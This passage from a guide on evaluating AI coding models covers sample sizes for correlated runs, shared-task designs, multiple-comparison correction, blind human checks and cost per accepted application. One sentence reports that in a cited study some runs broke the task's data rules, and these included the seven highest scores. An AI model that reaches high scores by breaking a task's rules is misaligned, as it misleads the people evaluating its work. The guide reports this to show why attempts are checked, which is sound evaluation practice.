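The formula assumes independent runs, but three runs of one task are not independent, because some tasks are easy for a model and others hard. JoyFrontBench's share of mixed results (48.6%, against about 75% for independent runs) implies a correlation between runs of the same problem of about 1 − 48.6/75 = 0.35. The number of independent runs that would give the same precision is then:

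```text
equivalent runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)
                = 210 / (1 + 2 × 0.35) ≈ 124
```

Each model's 210 runs were therefore just enough to separate Qwen3.8 Max from GLM-5.3. The margin of error for each success rate also grows from about ±7 points to ±9.

New tasks add more information than repeats. With a correlation of 0.35 between runs of the same task, even unlimited repeats of 30 tasks would give no more information than about 86 independent runs (30 / 0.35). Repeats are still useful because they show whether a model succeeds reliably or only sometimes.

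A team needs fewer tasks if it gives both models the same ones, because a hard task lowers both scores and its effect partly cancels out in the difference. The size of the reduction depends on how much the same tasks are hard for both models. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates on each task, the value Miller uses in an example, and again uses success rates of 57.62% and 40.00%.

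| Design | Tasks per model | Runs per model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different tasks, one run each | 123 | 123 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 101 | 101 |
| Different tasks, three runs each | 70 | 210 |
| Same tasks, three runs each | 48 | 144 |

Under the same assumptions, a trial with 30 shared tasks and three runs of each can reliably detect a gap of about 23 points. That is enough to rule out a clearly worse model, but rarely enough to rank two good ones. If the shortlisted models score within a few points of each other, the team can reasonably choose by cost, speed or looks.

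Comparing several models raises the chance of a false alarm. Four models make six pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is up to 30%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as matching results task by task. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can make this correction and calculate sample sizes.

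Several attempts can be worthwhile even when the results are not enough to rank the models. In JoyFrontBench, a model succeeded at least once in three OpenHands runs on about 75% of problems, compared with 51.5% for a single run. A team that makes three attempts and keeps a working one could get most of that benefit, if someone can tell which one works. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, ten of the 312 main runs broke the task's data rules, and these included the seven highest scores. A team should therefore check each attempt against the mandatory criteria before choosing the best one.

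### Checking function and then looks

Automated judges overlook faults and sometimes report working features as broken, so a person should try the main workflow in each application. If three models each attempt 30 tasks three times, they produce 270 applications, which take 45 hours to check at ten minutes each. A script can first remove the ones that do not build or open.

The tester follows the written steps and records pass or fail for each criterion. To keep the test blind, a colleague removes model names from the files and shuffles the applications. A second person should repeat some of the checks, and a third should settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the criteria are probably unclear.

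People who did not test whether the applications work can then compare how they look. They see two accepted applications for the same task side by side and choose the better-looking one or call a tie. Both applications use the same screen size and sample data, and their left and right positions are assigned at random. Including only accepted applications keeps an attractive but broken page from winning. The team should report the result separately from the acceptance rate, because adding the two would let good looks make up for failures such as lost data. A model with few accepted applications will have few comparisons, so its score for looks will be less certain.

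### What does an accepted application cost?

The price of one attempt can be misleading because failed attempts also cost money. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. For a whole trial, this equals total spending divided by the number of accepted applications. The figures below are invented and assume that paying a person to check one application costs 10 dollars.

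| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted applications | 24 | 42 |
| Model charges | $120 | $240 |
| Cost of checking | $600 | $600 |
| Model charges per attempt | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Model charges per accepted application | $5.00 | $5.71 |
| Full cost per accepted application | $30.00 | $20.00 |

Model A costs half as much as Model B per attempt and slightly less per accepted application if the team counts only what it pays for the model. When the team includes the cost of checking, Model B is a third cheaper per accepted application, because testers spend less time on applications they reject.

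The harness also affects cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number solved. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job with the same model cost 8 cents in the pi harness and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of that gap came from the prompt cache, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. A team should therefore use the charges from its own runs instead of multiplying a public token count by a list price.

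An average cost can also hide tasks that a model never completes. If Model A's 24 successes all came from eight easy tasks, paying for more attempts would not complete the other tasks. The team should list those tasks separately and record, for each, the time a developer needs to repair the best failed version. If a typical repair takes five minutes, a model with a lower acceptance rate may still be cheaper.
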